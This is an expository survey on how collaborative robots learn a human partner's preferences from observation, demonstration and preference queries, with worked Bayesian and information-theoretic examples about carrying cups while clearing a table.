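# Asking a human partner to compare behaviours: preference queries, observation and demonstration as ways to learn objectives in shared tasks

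## What does a robot need to learn from the person it works with?

Preference learning is the branch of robotics that studies how a robot can learn the way a particular person wants a job done from what that person does, demonstrates or says in answer to questions. Much of it was developed in laboratories where the person only had to teach. In a kitchen or workshop, the person usually has their own work to do, often the same work as the robot, and this changes which learning methods make sense.

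A person and a robot are clearing a table after dinner, both carrying things to the kitchen. The robot can carry a cup quickly, tilting it on the turns, or slowly, keeping it upright. It does not know which the person would prefer. Someone who wants to sit down again may not mind a few drops of coffee on the floor, unless the carpet is new.

Work of this kind, in which a person and a robot both act towards a shared outcome, is a joint task, and the person in it is the robot's partner. The outcome itself is no mystery. Both sides know that the table should end up empty, and either can check by looking. The robot is missing only the preference about how to get there. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, build this split into their mathematics. They studied people assembling pizzas with a robot, and they wrote the total reward,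 the score that behaviour earns, as

R = R_goal + γ R_pref

where γ sets how much the preference counts beside the goal. Their robot knows R_goal from the start and has to learn R_pref. Keeping the two apart has a practical point: a robot that never moves never spills anything, and no partner wants that one. Candon and colleagues also assume that the preference never conflicts with the goal. That seems fair for most tables, though not for the owner who would sooner leave the crystal where it is than let a robot touch it.

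People can have complex preferences about how a robot does a task. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) studied household chores and grocery checkouts, and treated the right way to move an object as dependent on the objects and people around it. For example, a robot should carry a full cup near a laptop differently from an empty one near a sink.

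### Reward, belief and noisy choices

The robot needs the preference in a form it can compute with. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the usual one. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete course of behaviour, as a sequence of states and actions: every position of the arm and the cup from table to sink. Features, written φ(ξ), are numbers that anyone could measure on that trajectory, such as its speed or how level the cup stayed. Weights, written w, are how much the partner cares about each feature. The reward function in its commonest form multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up:

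R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

Suppose the robot scores speed and uprightness from 0 to 1. The quick carry gets 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for uprightness, and the careful carry gets 0.4 and 1.0. A partner in a hurry might have weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for uprightness, which makes the quick carry worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and the careful one 0.52. If the weights were swapped, the quick carry would be worth 0.42 and the careful one 0.88. The robot knows the features and can calculate these values for any weights, but it doesn't know its partner's weights.

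So it keeps a belief, b(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights the partner might have. Each time the partner does something informative, the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b_new(w) ∝ P(choice | w) × b_old(w)

For each candidate set of weights, the robot calculates how likely a person with those weights would be to make the choice the partner just made. It multiplies the candidate's old probability by this likelihood, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

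The rule needs a value for "how likely", and people are not consistent enough for an all-or-nothing one. A partner in a hurry will sometimes pick the slow carry, because they misjudged it or were looking at the sink. Most of the field therefore uses the Boltzmann model, or noisy-choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option c rises with the exponential of its reward:

P(c | w) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

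The sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. β is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they come to choose the best option almost every time. For the hurried partner, the two carries differ by 0.26, so that partner picks the quick one 56% of the time when β is 1 and 93% of the time when β is 10.

Psychologists and economists used this formula long before roboticists did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also derive it by assuming that people settle for choices that are good enough. If you know only that someone's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

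How well the robot learns depends a good deal on the value of β it assumes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied this value in a simulated navigation task where one agent taught another by steering. The learner did best with an intermediate value. A learner that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many different weights that share the same best trajectory.

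### Watching, being shown, and asking

Jeon and colleagues observe that nearly everything a person does around a robot can count as a choice from a set of options, so one formula can cover very different kinds of evidence. Three kinds matter for the table.

- **Observation**: the partner carries their own cups to the kitchen, slowly, one in each hand. Nobody meant this as a lesson. The robot treats it as a choice among all the things the partner could have done just then, and shifts its belief towards weights that favour uprightness. Researchers also call this implicit feedback.
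- **Demonstration**: the partner puts down the plates, takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it to the sink with a cup in the gripper. The partner has now chosen one trajectory out of all the trajectories the arm could follow.
- **Preference query**: the robot shows two ways of carrying the cup, perhaps as short clips on a screen, and asks which is better. With two options on offer this is a pairwise query.

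Only a preference query makes the set of options explicit. With observation and demonstration, the robot has to guess what the partner was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Bıyık describes the robot as passive during a demonstration because the person decides what to show, whereas in a query the robot can pick the two trajectories that would settle whatever it is most unsure about. However, the person's reply to a query is only a choice between those two.

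Observation requires no extra effort from the partner, but it relies on an extra assumption. Candon and colleagues use the same weights w for the partner's own actions and the actions the partner wants from the robot, so the way the partner carries cups shows how they want the robot to carry them. This assumption fails for anyone who trusts their own hands more than a gripper. Some actions also provide no information about the partner's objective. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a person and a robot building one of two block shapes together. The person starts by putting down a block, and because both shapes begin that way, the robot's belief does not change. Similarly, a partner who starts by taking out the bread basket gives the robot no information about cups.

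### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the whole situation a formal definition, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the older problem of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour.) It is a game for two players, a human and a robot, with these rules:

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a set of reward parameters θ, which play the part of the weights w. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how probable each value was beforehand.
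2. At every step both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(state, human action, robot action; θ).

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to 2014 work by Fern and others on "hidden-goal" problems, and use the now common name "assistance game". The shared reward ties the robot's success to what the human actually values, but the robot does not take on the human's tastes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot should learn that a person wants coffee in the morning, without coming to want coffee for itself.

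They also proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the players' actions depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. The robot doesn't have to remember who carried which cup once it has used that history to update its belief.

The human benefits when the robot learns, so the game gives the human a reason to teach, even if their own work is worth less as a result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would make ninety more, worth 45.9, when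 fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 when the robot makes fifty of each. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

Observation and demonstration overlap more than their definitions suggest. A partner who knows the robot is watching may carry the cups a little more carefully than usual, to show it that care matters.

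The definition assumes that the person knows θ, but Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) object in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that people are often still finding out what they want. Somebody with a new carpet may learn how much they mind coffee on it only after a spill. It was also doubtful whether anyone could solve such a game at a realistic size, since the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Earlier work had handled fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. Working alone, a simulated builder needed 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, it needed 158 and got more of the house finished.

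Their setting also shows that the robot can help before it knows everything. Digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the house the person has in mind, while the final decorations take a lot. At the table, the robot can stack the empty plates whatever it believes about w, but it needs to know more before it touches the cups.

### How a joint task differs from a teaching session

In a teaching session, the person's only job is to give the robot feedback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model one common version as two phases, in which the robot first learns and then works alone with what it has learned. Mistakes in the learning phase do little harm, because someone can, for example, put a cup back and start again.

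A joint task has no such boundary. The partner is busy, so answering a question takes their eyes or hands off the plates. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, notes that even people with nothing else to do give less feedback as an interaction goes on, and tend to stop once they are satisfied with the robot's performance. She expects even less feedback from people occupied with their own part of the work. The robot therefore can't easily tell whether a silent partner is satisfied or too busy to respond.

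The person and the robot also act at the same time, which makes the person's reactions harder to interpret. Candon asks whether a partner who winces is reacting to something the robot did or to their own slip. The robot's mistakes also have immediate consequences. If it wrongly guesses that its partner wants speed, it may spill coffee on the carpet. Timing matters too. *Learning to Assist* (2026) trained robots by imitation on recordings of people and robots working together, and found that the robots could commit to an action too early, end up in situations unlike any in the recordings, and fail.

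In compensation, a partner gives the robot evidence continuously just by working, whereas a teacher gives evidence only while teaching.

### Accuracy and effort

Any method of learning from a partner has to be judged by how accurate the learned objective is and how much effort the partner has to make.

Researchers measure accuracy in several ways. Candon and colleagues use the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Others use the correlation between learned and true rewards, or the regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored the same simulated learners by regret and by two measures of distance, and found relatively little correlation among the three. The table shows how these measures can disagree. If the two weights add up to one, the quick carry is better when the weight on speed is above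 about 0.58, and the careful carry is better below that. A robot that estimates this weight at 0.3 when it is really 0.1 still carries the cup correctly, while one that estimates 0.6 when it is really 0.55 has a smaller error but chooses the quick carry and spills. Regret probably matters most to a partner.

A person's effort can mean the number of questions they answer, the minutes this takes, or how taxing it feels. Most studies measure how taxing it feels with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers mental and physical demand, among other things. Feedback efficiency is how much the robot learns per question, per minute or per unit of perceived effort.

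*CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose preference queries, measured both the accuracy of the learned rewards and the mental workload of the people who taught them. Participants compared pairs of robot trajectories, and the researchers correlated the learned rewards with the true ones and collected NASA-TLX scores. Median mental workload was 1.83 with the new method, against 2.67 and 2.33 with two alternatives. The researchers supplied the true rewards themselves. For instance, they told participants that the robot could cross grass but that doing so might use more energy. A real partner's true rewards are unknown, so these accuracy figures show only how well a robot recovers a preference assigned by an experimenter, and a real partner's preference may be vaguer.

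## What can the robot learn by watching or being shown, and where does that fall short?

Suppose the partner guides the robot's arm by hand to the sink, slowly and with the cup level. The robot can learn about the partner's weights from this only if it considers what else the partner could have done with the arm. In the noisy-choice formula, the numerator is for the demonstrated trajectory, and the denominator sums over every trajectory the arm could have followed.

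Three trajectories are enough to show how this works. Two are the quick carry and the careful carry from the earlier example. The third is a middling carry that scores 0.75 for speed and 0.8 for uprightness. The partner is either hurried, with weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for uprightness, or careful, with the weights swapped. If β is 10, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Carry demonstrated | Hurried partner | Careful partner |
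|---|---|---|
| Quick | 53% | 1% |
| Middling | 43% | 29% |
| Careful | 4% | 71% |

A robot that starts out 50% sure its partner is careful becomes 95% sure after seeing the careful carry. Seeing the middling carry instead only lowers that to 40%, because both kinds of partner carry that way fairly often.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, multiply the probabilities of several demonstrations, assuming that people ignore their earlier demonstrations when they give a new one. A real arm has far too many possible trajectories to sum over, so researchers usually estimate the sum from a sample. Bıyık and colleagues' update rule instead keeps only the numerator, which is convenient but can change the conclusion. In the three-carry example, this shortcut would make the middling carry weak evidence for a careful partner (57%)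 when it is really weak evidence for a hurried one.

Observation works the same way, except that the robot usually scores one action at a time. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the best future reward that can follow. In a joint task, that future reward depends partly on what the robot does. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) therefore calculate these values from the robot's behaviour as well as the person's. Otherwise, a robot blocking a kitchen doorway might conclude that its partner is waiting out of caution, when the partner simply can't get past.

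### Why one demonstration can carry more than one comparison

A pairwise query has two possible answers, so the reply can give the robot at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. A demonstration can give it more, because the person picks one trajectory out of many.

Suppose the partner chooses perfectly consistently, and the weight on speed could be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot asks the partner to choose between the quick and careful carries, the answer shows whether the weight is above or below 0.58, which gives 0.98 bits of information on average. If the partner instead demonstrates whichever of the three carries they like best, a careful carry means the weight is below 0.36, a middling one means it is between 0.36 and 0.77, and a quick one means it is above 0.77. The demonstration gives 1.55 bits on average, and it could give more with a real arm, which can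 move in far more than three ways.

Jeon and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. A comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat surface and rules out one side. A demonstration makes one such cut for every trajectory the person passed over. Their example is a small grid with a goal and a rug that may get dirty. When a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot can learn that crossing the rug is bad, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration also rules out the weights under which reaching the goal would be bad, because the person could have stopped short of it and didn't.

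All this depends on the person having been free to choose among the alternatives, and on the alternatives differing in ways that matter.

### When the fastest route is also the most careful

The partner is now carrying cups to the kitchen while the robot watches, and there are two possible routes. The route through the doorway is short and flat, so it scores 0.9 for both speed and uprightness. The route round the sofa is longer and crosses a rumpled rug, so it scores 0.5 for both. The partner goes through the doorway.

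A hurried partner values the doorway at 0.9 and the sofa route at 0.5. So does a careful partner. With β at 10, each of them takes the doorway 98% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives

P(careful | doorway) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.5

Later trips change nothing either, because each one multiplies the weight of both possibilities by the same number, so the robot stays at 50/50 however long it watches. Even a rare trip round the sofa wouldn't help, since both partners are equally unlikely to make it.

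Exact ties are rare, but near ties are almost as bad. Suppose the sofa route scores 0.6 for uprightness instead of 0.5. A hurried partner then takes the doorway 97.8% of the time and a careful one 96.1%. The robot would need to see about 165 consecutive trips through the doorway to be 95% sure that its partner is hurried. It would also be relying on the noise model to predict exactly how often people take an obviously worse route, and the model is a convenient formula that may not be that accurate.

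### Robot arms are hard to steer

In a demonstration, the partner can choose something more revealing than the doorway, but they have to make the robot do it, and robot arms are awkward to control.

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach an arm to drop a peg in a bowl, touch a point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each person taught every task in three ways: by guiding the arm by hand, with a joystick, and with hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The researchers then replayed the recordings to test whether the robot could repeat the task in the same conditions. Peg picking went well with every method, and best with the joystick, which succeeded in 99% of replays. Cable wrapping succeeded in only 58% of replays after hand guidance, 53% after the joystick and 49% after gestures. Guiding the arm by hand through the cable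 task took about 24 seconds, while the other two methods took more than a minute.

Most of the failures were slipped grasps, poor alignment and unfinished wrapping. People seldom misunderstood the task. So they knew what they wanted from the robot, but the recording showed something else.

Guiding a robot arm by hand also seems quicker to learn. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), twelve students practised each method until they felt confident, and they needed less practice with hand guidance than with virtual-reality controls or a spacemouse, a desktop device for steering in three dimensions. In a joint task, though, the person has to stop carrying the plates to guide the arm.

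Random slips do limited harm, because the robot can assume a lower β and draw weaker conclusions. Slips that always go the same way are worse. Suppose the arm is so stiff that the partner can only move it slowly. The careful carry is then the only one they can demonstrate, so demonstrating it is no evidence of what they prefer. A robot that assumes all three carries were available will still assign a 95% probability to its partner being careful.

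Results from eight people and one awkward cable are weak evidence about carrying a cup, which is probably more like the peg task than the cable task. But keeping a cup level on turns is harder than dropping a peg in a bowl, and the probe task, which needed careful alignment, succeeded in 72% to 83% of replays.

### People may want the robot to behave differently from them

When the robot learns by observation, the partner does the task with their own hands and doesn't have to steer the robot. But this method assumes that the partner wants the robot to act as they do.

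*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in a driving simulator. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course with traffic, lane changes and turns. At a later session they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the course in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own. The researchers did not tell participants that their own driving was among the four, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobbles so that participants would not recognise it.

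Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the fifteen preferred someone else's driving on at least one of the four test tasks. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. One participant complained about their own driving, saying "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

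The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others people preferred, on average, driving that was more aggressive than their own. A robot therefore can't fix the problem by copying its partner and adding a fixed amount of caution. The simulator also didn't move, which may have affected how fast the driving felt, and participants could choose from only four styles, which might not have included their ideal.

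More observation makes this problem worse. A partner may carry their own cups quickly but want the gripper to move slowly. Each cup they carry makes the robot more certain that it should move quickly too. Its belief narrows as it should, but around the partner's weights for their own carrying.

People have other habits that can bias their demonstrations in ways that don't average out. Bıyık and colleagues point to earlier work in which people facing risky choices were consistently too cautious or too bold, depending on what they stood to gain or lose.

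### People attend to some things and neglect others

Even a partner who wants the robot to do exactly as they do may not show everything they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who guides a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances. Either the person doesn't mind coffee near the laptop, or they had too much else to think about.

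Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient, which stands for how much attention the person paid to it:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

If the person ignored the laptop, its coefficient is zero, and its weight could take any value without changing the probability of what the robot saw. If the person doesn't care about the laptop, the weight itself is zero. Both cases produce the same demonstrations, so the robot can't distinguish between them, just as it couldn't with the two partners at the doorway.

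The robot can at least detect which features are in doubt, because when people attend to a feature, its value varies little between demonstrations. Suppose the cup always tilts by two or three degrees over five demonstrations, but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres. The person probably chose the tilt deliberately but may not have been attending to the distance.

Some features vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues first simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and demonstrators who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation in the person's demonstrations. It names those features ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations with them in mind. When learning the reward, it gives the named features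 a high coefficient in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old. In simulation, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

Merker and colleagues also tried it with twelve people and a real arm. They told everyone the four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. They started with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one feature, and participants added three more in each of three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, first performed the motion it currently thought best, or named the neglected feature. The researchers then scored how well the learned reward picked out good trajectories, on a scale where the best and worst test trajectories were 1 apart. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016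 when the robot first performed its motion.

The gain came largely from the weighting. When the researchers removed it and treated all the demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even for people who had heard the explanation. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation did lead people to control the other features less tightly, but its main benefit seems to be that the robot can use what the person was thinking about to interpret the demonstration.

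The study didn't test whether the robot can recognise a person who really is indifferent, which is the harder half of the problem. Every participant was told to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one. In the simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, Merker and colleagues used a language model to judge which features a typical person would care about, and the robot didn't ask about the rest. This saves the partner some pointless questions, but the robot would miss an unusual concern, such as one about the fruit bowl.

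In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object that their earlier method puts the work back on a person who has already struggled to show the feature. They also warn that a belief built from the original demonstrations can be misleading about neglected features, as well as vague. For example, the robot may have picked up a pattern in the laptop distances that the partner never intended, which it then has to unlearn.

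### A partner who teaches

So far, the partner has either demonstrated the best behaviour they can or simply done the work. In an assistance game, as in the paperclips and staples example, they may do better by acting in ways that teach the robot their objective.

At the doorway, a careful partner could stop for a moment to steady the cup. Suppose this lowers the speed score from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises uprightness from 0.9 to 0.95. The pause would then lower a careful partner's overall score from 0.90 to 0.88, and a hurried partner's from 0.90 to 0.67. If β is 10 and the pause is among the options, a robot that starts at 50/50 and sees the pause becomes 83% sure that its partner is careful.

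Adding the pause also changes what the robot learns from an ordinary trip. A hurried partner now walks straight through 89% of the time and a careful one 54% of the time, so a single trip without a pause raises the robot's belief that the partner is hurried to 62%. When the robot was considering only two routes, it learned nothing from the same trip. This is one reason to be wary of leaving the robot to guess the options.

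Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested deliberate teaching in the same simulated navigation task in which they varied β. The demonstrator steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The robot watched for half the available time, then acted alone from a random starting position. An "expert" demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. An "instructive" one chose the trajectory τ that maximised

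φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward of the demonstration. The second penalises the demonstrator for straying from φ_θ, the feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true reward parameters θ. The size of the penalty depends on η. The instructive demonstrator therefore gives up some reward to leave the robot with a more accurate impression.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive demonstrator visited both valuable areas, and the robot's estimate came much closer to the true reward. The researchers ran the comparison on 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, with either three or ten features. Instructive demonstrations did better in both cases on all three measures, including regret.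 The robot interpreted both demonstrators as experts, so it didn't need to know that it was being taught.

No people took part, and the simulated teacher, unlike a person, knew θ exactly and knew how the robot learned. Merker and colleagues' study with the real arm gives some reason to doubt that people would teach as well. When the robot performed its best motion and left people to work out what it had misunderstood, they often picked the wrong feature to emphasise. A partner who can't tell what the robot has missed will have trouble teaching it. Teaching also doesn't help people who are mistaken about their own behaviour, as many of the drivers in Basu and colleagues' study were.

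### A robot that arranges the situation

In a joint task, the robot's actions change what the partner can do next, so the robot can act in ways that make the partner's choices more informative.

Suppose the robot stops in the doorway to load a tray. The partner then has to choose between a short cut across the carpet, which is fast but jolts the cup, and a long way through the hall, which is slow and smooth. If these routes score the same as the quick and careful carries, a hurried partner takes the short cut 93% of the time and a careful one takes the hall 99% of the time. The robot was still at 50/50 after watching fifty trips through the doorway, but seeing a single trip through the hall makes it 93% sure that the partner is careful.

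Kleine Büning and colleagues studied this idea in a game where the robot chooses its behaviour first and the human then responds to it. One of their test cases is a grid of 49 cells with locked doors between them. The human moves a cart around the grid to collect three rewards, and only the human knows where they are. The robot can unlock two doors at a time, so it effectively designs the maze the human has to cross. The human's path through one maze may fit many possible reward locations, and their path through a different maze rules some of these out.

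Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, in principle, a single well-chosen situation could be enough to identify the human's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point, which don't affect anyone's choices. The proof assumes that the human always responds optimally and that the robot can make any action lead to any outcome. Some robot behaviour then exists for which the human's response fits only the true reward function. The researchers rightly call the second assumption very strong. A robot clearing a table can block a doorway or move a tray, but it can't control where every action leads.

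In their simpler, practical method, the robot starts each round by picking a reward function that fits everything it has seen so far. It then helps as well as it can, assuming that function is the true one. The human's response may show that the guess is wrong, in which case the robot drops it and others like it. The robot therefore learns by trying to help, without having to run separate tests.

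In simulations, the robot lost much less reward per round after a few rounds, and far less than a robot that saw the human's response to just one maze. The researchers also simulated a human who made noisy choices and a robot that saw only the paths taken. Watching many paths through the same maze improved the robot's estimate, but watching the human in new mazes improved it much more, which is a milder form of the doorway problem.

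The simulated human knew what the robot would do before choosing a response, which real partners often don't. Rearranging the situation can also leave the partner worse off. With the doorway blocked, the careful partner's best route is worth 0.88 instead of 0.90, and the hurried partner's is worth 0.78. Someone trying to clear a table may reasonably object if the robot keeps doing this.

The gap that Basu and colleagues found remains even with a better arrangement. Blocking the doorway shows how the partner chooses to carry a cup, but they may want the robot to carry it differently. To learn that, the robot needs their opinion of how it carries the cup.

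## What does one answer tell the robot, and what kinds of question can it ask?

The robot can ask for that opinion by showing the partner two ways of carrying the cup and asking which is better. Suppose it scores each path on speed and on how level the cup stays, each from 0 to 2. Path A is a dash to the kitchen with the cup at an angle, so its features are (2, 0). Path B is slow and keeps the cup perfectly level, so its features are (0, 2). The partner may have weights of (1, 0) and care only about speed, or weights of (0, 1) and care only about a level cup. Before asking, the robot treats these as equally likely.

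With only two options, the noisy-choice formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A | w) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

The second version shows that only the gap between the two rewards matters. A partner who likes both paths will answer the same way as a partner who hates both, if the gap is the same. The robot therefore can't learn from a comparison whether either path is good enough.

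To a partner who cares about speed, path A is worth 2 and path B is worth 0. If β is 1, this partner picks A 88% of the time. A partner who cares about a level cup picks A only 12% of the time. When the answer is "A", Bayes' rule gives

P(speed | "A") = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

The answer "A" has raised the robot's confidence that the partner has the objective favouring A from 50% to 88%. The other 12% is the chance that the partner wants a level cup and picked A by mistake. A second "A" to the same kind of question would raise the robot's confidence to 98%, but a "B" would return it to 50%.

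This calculation assumes that each answer is independent, as Bıyık and colleagues assume for both demonstrations and answers. Someone asked the same question twice will probably repeat their first answer, in which case the robot learns much less from the second than the calculation suggests.

### Why a comparison gives at most one bit

Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

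A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, and an 88/12 belief has an entropy of 0.53 bits. Either answer moves the robot's belief from 50/50 to 88/12 in one direction or the other, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. It would be 0.98 bits with a more reliable partner (β = 3) and 0.16 bits with a less reliable one (β = 0.5).

The same quantity has a second form, which makes the limit easier to see:

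information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) interpret the first term in *Asking Easy Questions* as the robot's uncertainty about what the partner will answer, and the second as the partner's uncertainty about the answer. In the example, the robot's model gives the partner an equal chance of picking either path, so the first term is 1 bit. The partner goes against their preference 12% of the time, so the second term is 0.53 bits.

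If a question has K possible answers, the first term can't be more than log₂ K bits, and the second can't be less than zero. A choice between two paths therefore gives at most 1 bit, a choice from four gives at most 2, and a choice from eight at most 3. For each extra bit, the partner has to look at twice as many paths.

The limit holds on average, and a single surprising answer can give more information. Suppose the robot is considering eight equally likely kinds of partner, all perfectly consistent, and only one of them would pick path A. The answer "A" identifies the partner's kind and gives 3 bits. But the robot gets that answer only one time in eight, and "B" gives 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

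Many questions give far less than the limit. With β at 1, comparing the quick and careful carries from the earlier example would give only 0.02 bits, because both kinds of partner score the two carries less than half a point apart. This is one reason researchers put so much work into choosing the pairs.

### Two paths, several paths and rankings

A pairwise query is easy to explain, but the time it takes to answer varies a lot. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), twenty people watched clips of simulated robots and averaged 8.7 comparisons a minute, or about seven seconds each. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, by Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), ten adults with paralysis compared videos of a kitchen robot and averaged 41 comparisons in half an hour, or about 44 seconds each. A pairwise query also fails when the partner has no real preference, because they have to pick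 one option anyway and the robot will treat that choice as evidence.

In a best-of-many query, the partner sees several paths and picks a favourite. The robot learns that the favourite is probably at least as good as each of the others. In the earlier example with three carries and a perfectly consistent partner, asking for the best of the three would give the robot as much information as a demonstration, and the partner wouldn't have to move the arm.

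An extra option can also make a question worse. For example, the robot could add a path C, which scores (1, 1), to the choice between A and B. Both kinds of partner value C at 1, so with β at 1 they both pick it 24% of the time, and the robot learns nothing when they do. The expected gain falls from 0.47 bits to 0.36. Partners also have to watch more clips and still remember the first after seeing the last.

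A full ranking gives the robot more information than a single choice of the best path. The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the partner picks the best path, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. In the example, the ranking "A, then C, then B" makes the robot 95% sure that its partner cares about speed, whereas picking A as the best of the three makes it only 88% sure. There are 6 ways to rank three paths and 24 ways to rank four, so a ranking can give at most 2.58 bits for three paths and 4.58 bits for four.

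Ranking requires the partner to think about the middle of the list, where they may hardly care about the order. A ranking of four paths contains six pairwise preferences, but counting these as six separate answers overstates what the partner has said, because anyone consistent who puts A above B and B above C will also put A above C.

People can make more comparisons if they consider behaviours in groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents an interactive tool for doing this and tests it against pairwise comparison with expert users, who spent 21 minutes on each method. The group tool led to better robot behaviour in seven of ten sessions, including the four best results. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two tools were equally good, the group tool would still do better in at least seven sessions about one time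 in six. The method also requires a separate teaching session, since nobody could spend 21 minutes sorting clips while clearing a table.

### "About equal", and judging one path alone

Partners who can't decide between two paths may want to say so. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues add an "about equal" button, and a number δ for the smallest difference that the partner notices. With β at 1, the model becomes

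P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A | w) × P(B | w)

If δ is zero, nobody presses the "about equal" button and the first line is Bradley-Terry again. If δ is 1, the value used in the simulations, a partner who cares about speed picks A 73% of the time, "about equal" 22% and B 5%. An answer of "A" then makes the robot 94% sure, compared with 88% when δ is zero, because a partner with the other preference would more often have pressed the button than picked A.

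Pressing the "about equal" button can also be informative. If the robot is considering a third kind of partner, who gives speed and levelness equal weight, this answer raises that partner's probability from 33% to 51%. It doesn't help the robot choose between the original two kinds, who press the button equally often. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that the extra option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. However, the simulated users pressed the button only in accordance with the formula. A real partner who is busy carrying plates might press it just to dismiss the question, and the robot would conclude that they had no preference even if they did.

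The robot can offer a slider instead of a button, so that the partner can show how much better one path is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used an online interface to judge videos of a robot arm serving. Reward functions learned from slider answers predicted held-out answers better than those learned from choices with a neutral option. However, people may use the slider differently, so a halfway setting may mean a strong preference for one person and a weaker one for another.

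The robot can also show a single path and ask whether it is acceptable. A comparison can't establish this, and the partner has only one clip to watch. Participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* gave about 14 ratings of single behaviours a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. On one task, where the two clips in a pair were often very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes yes-or-no ratings as fast and low-effort, but adds that a robot needs more of them because each one is so coarse.

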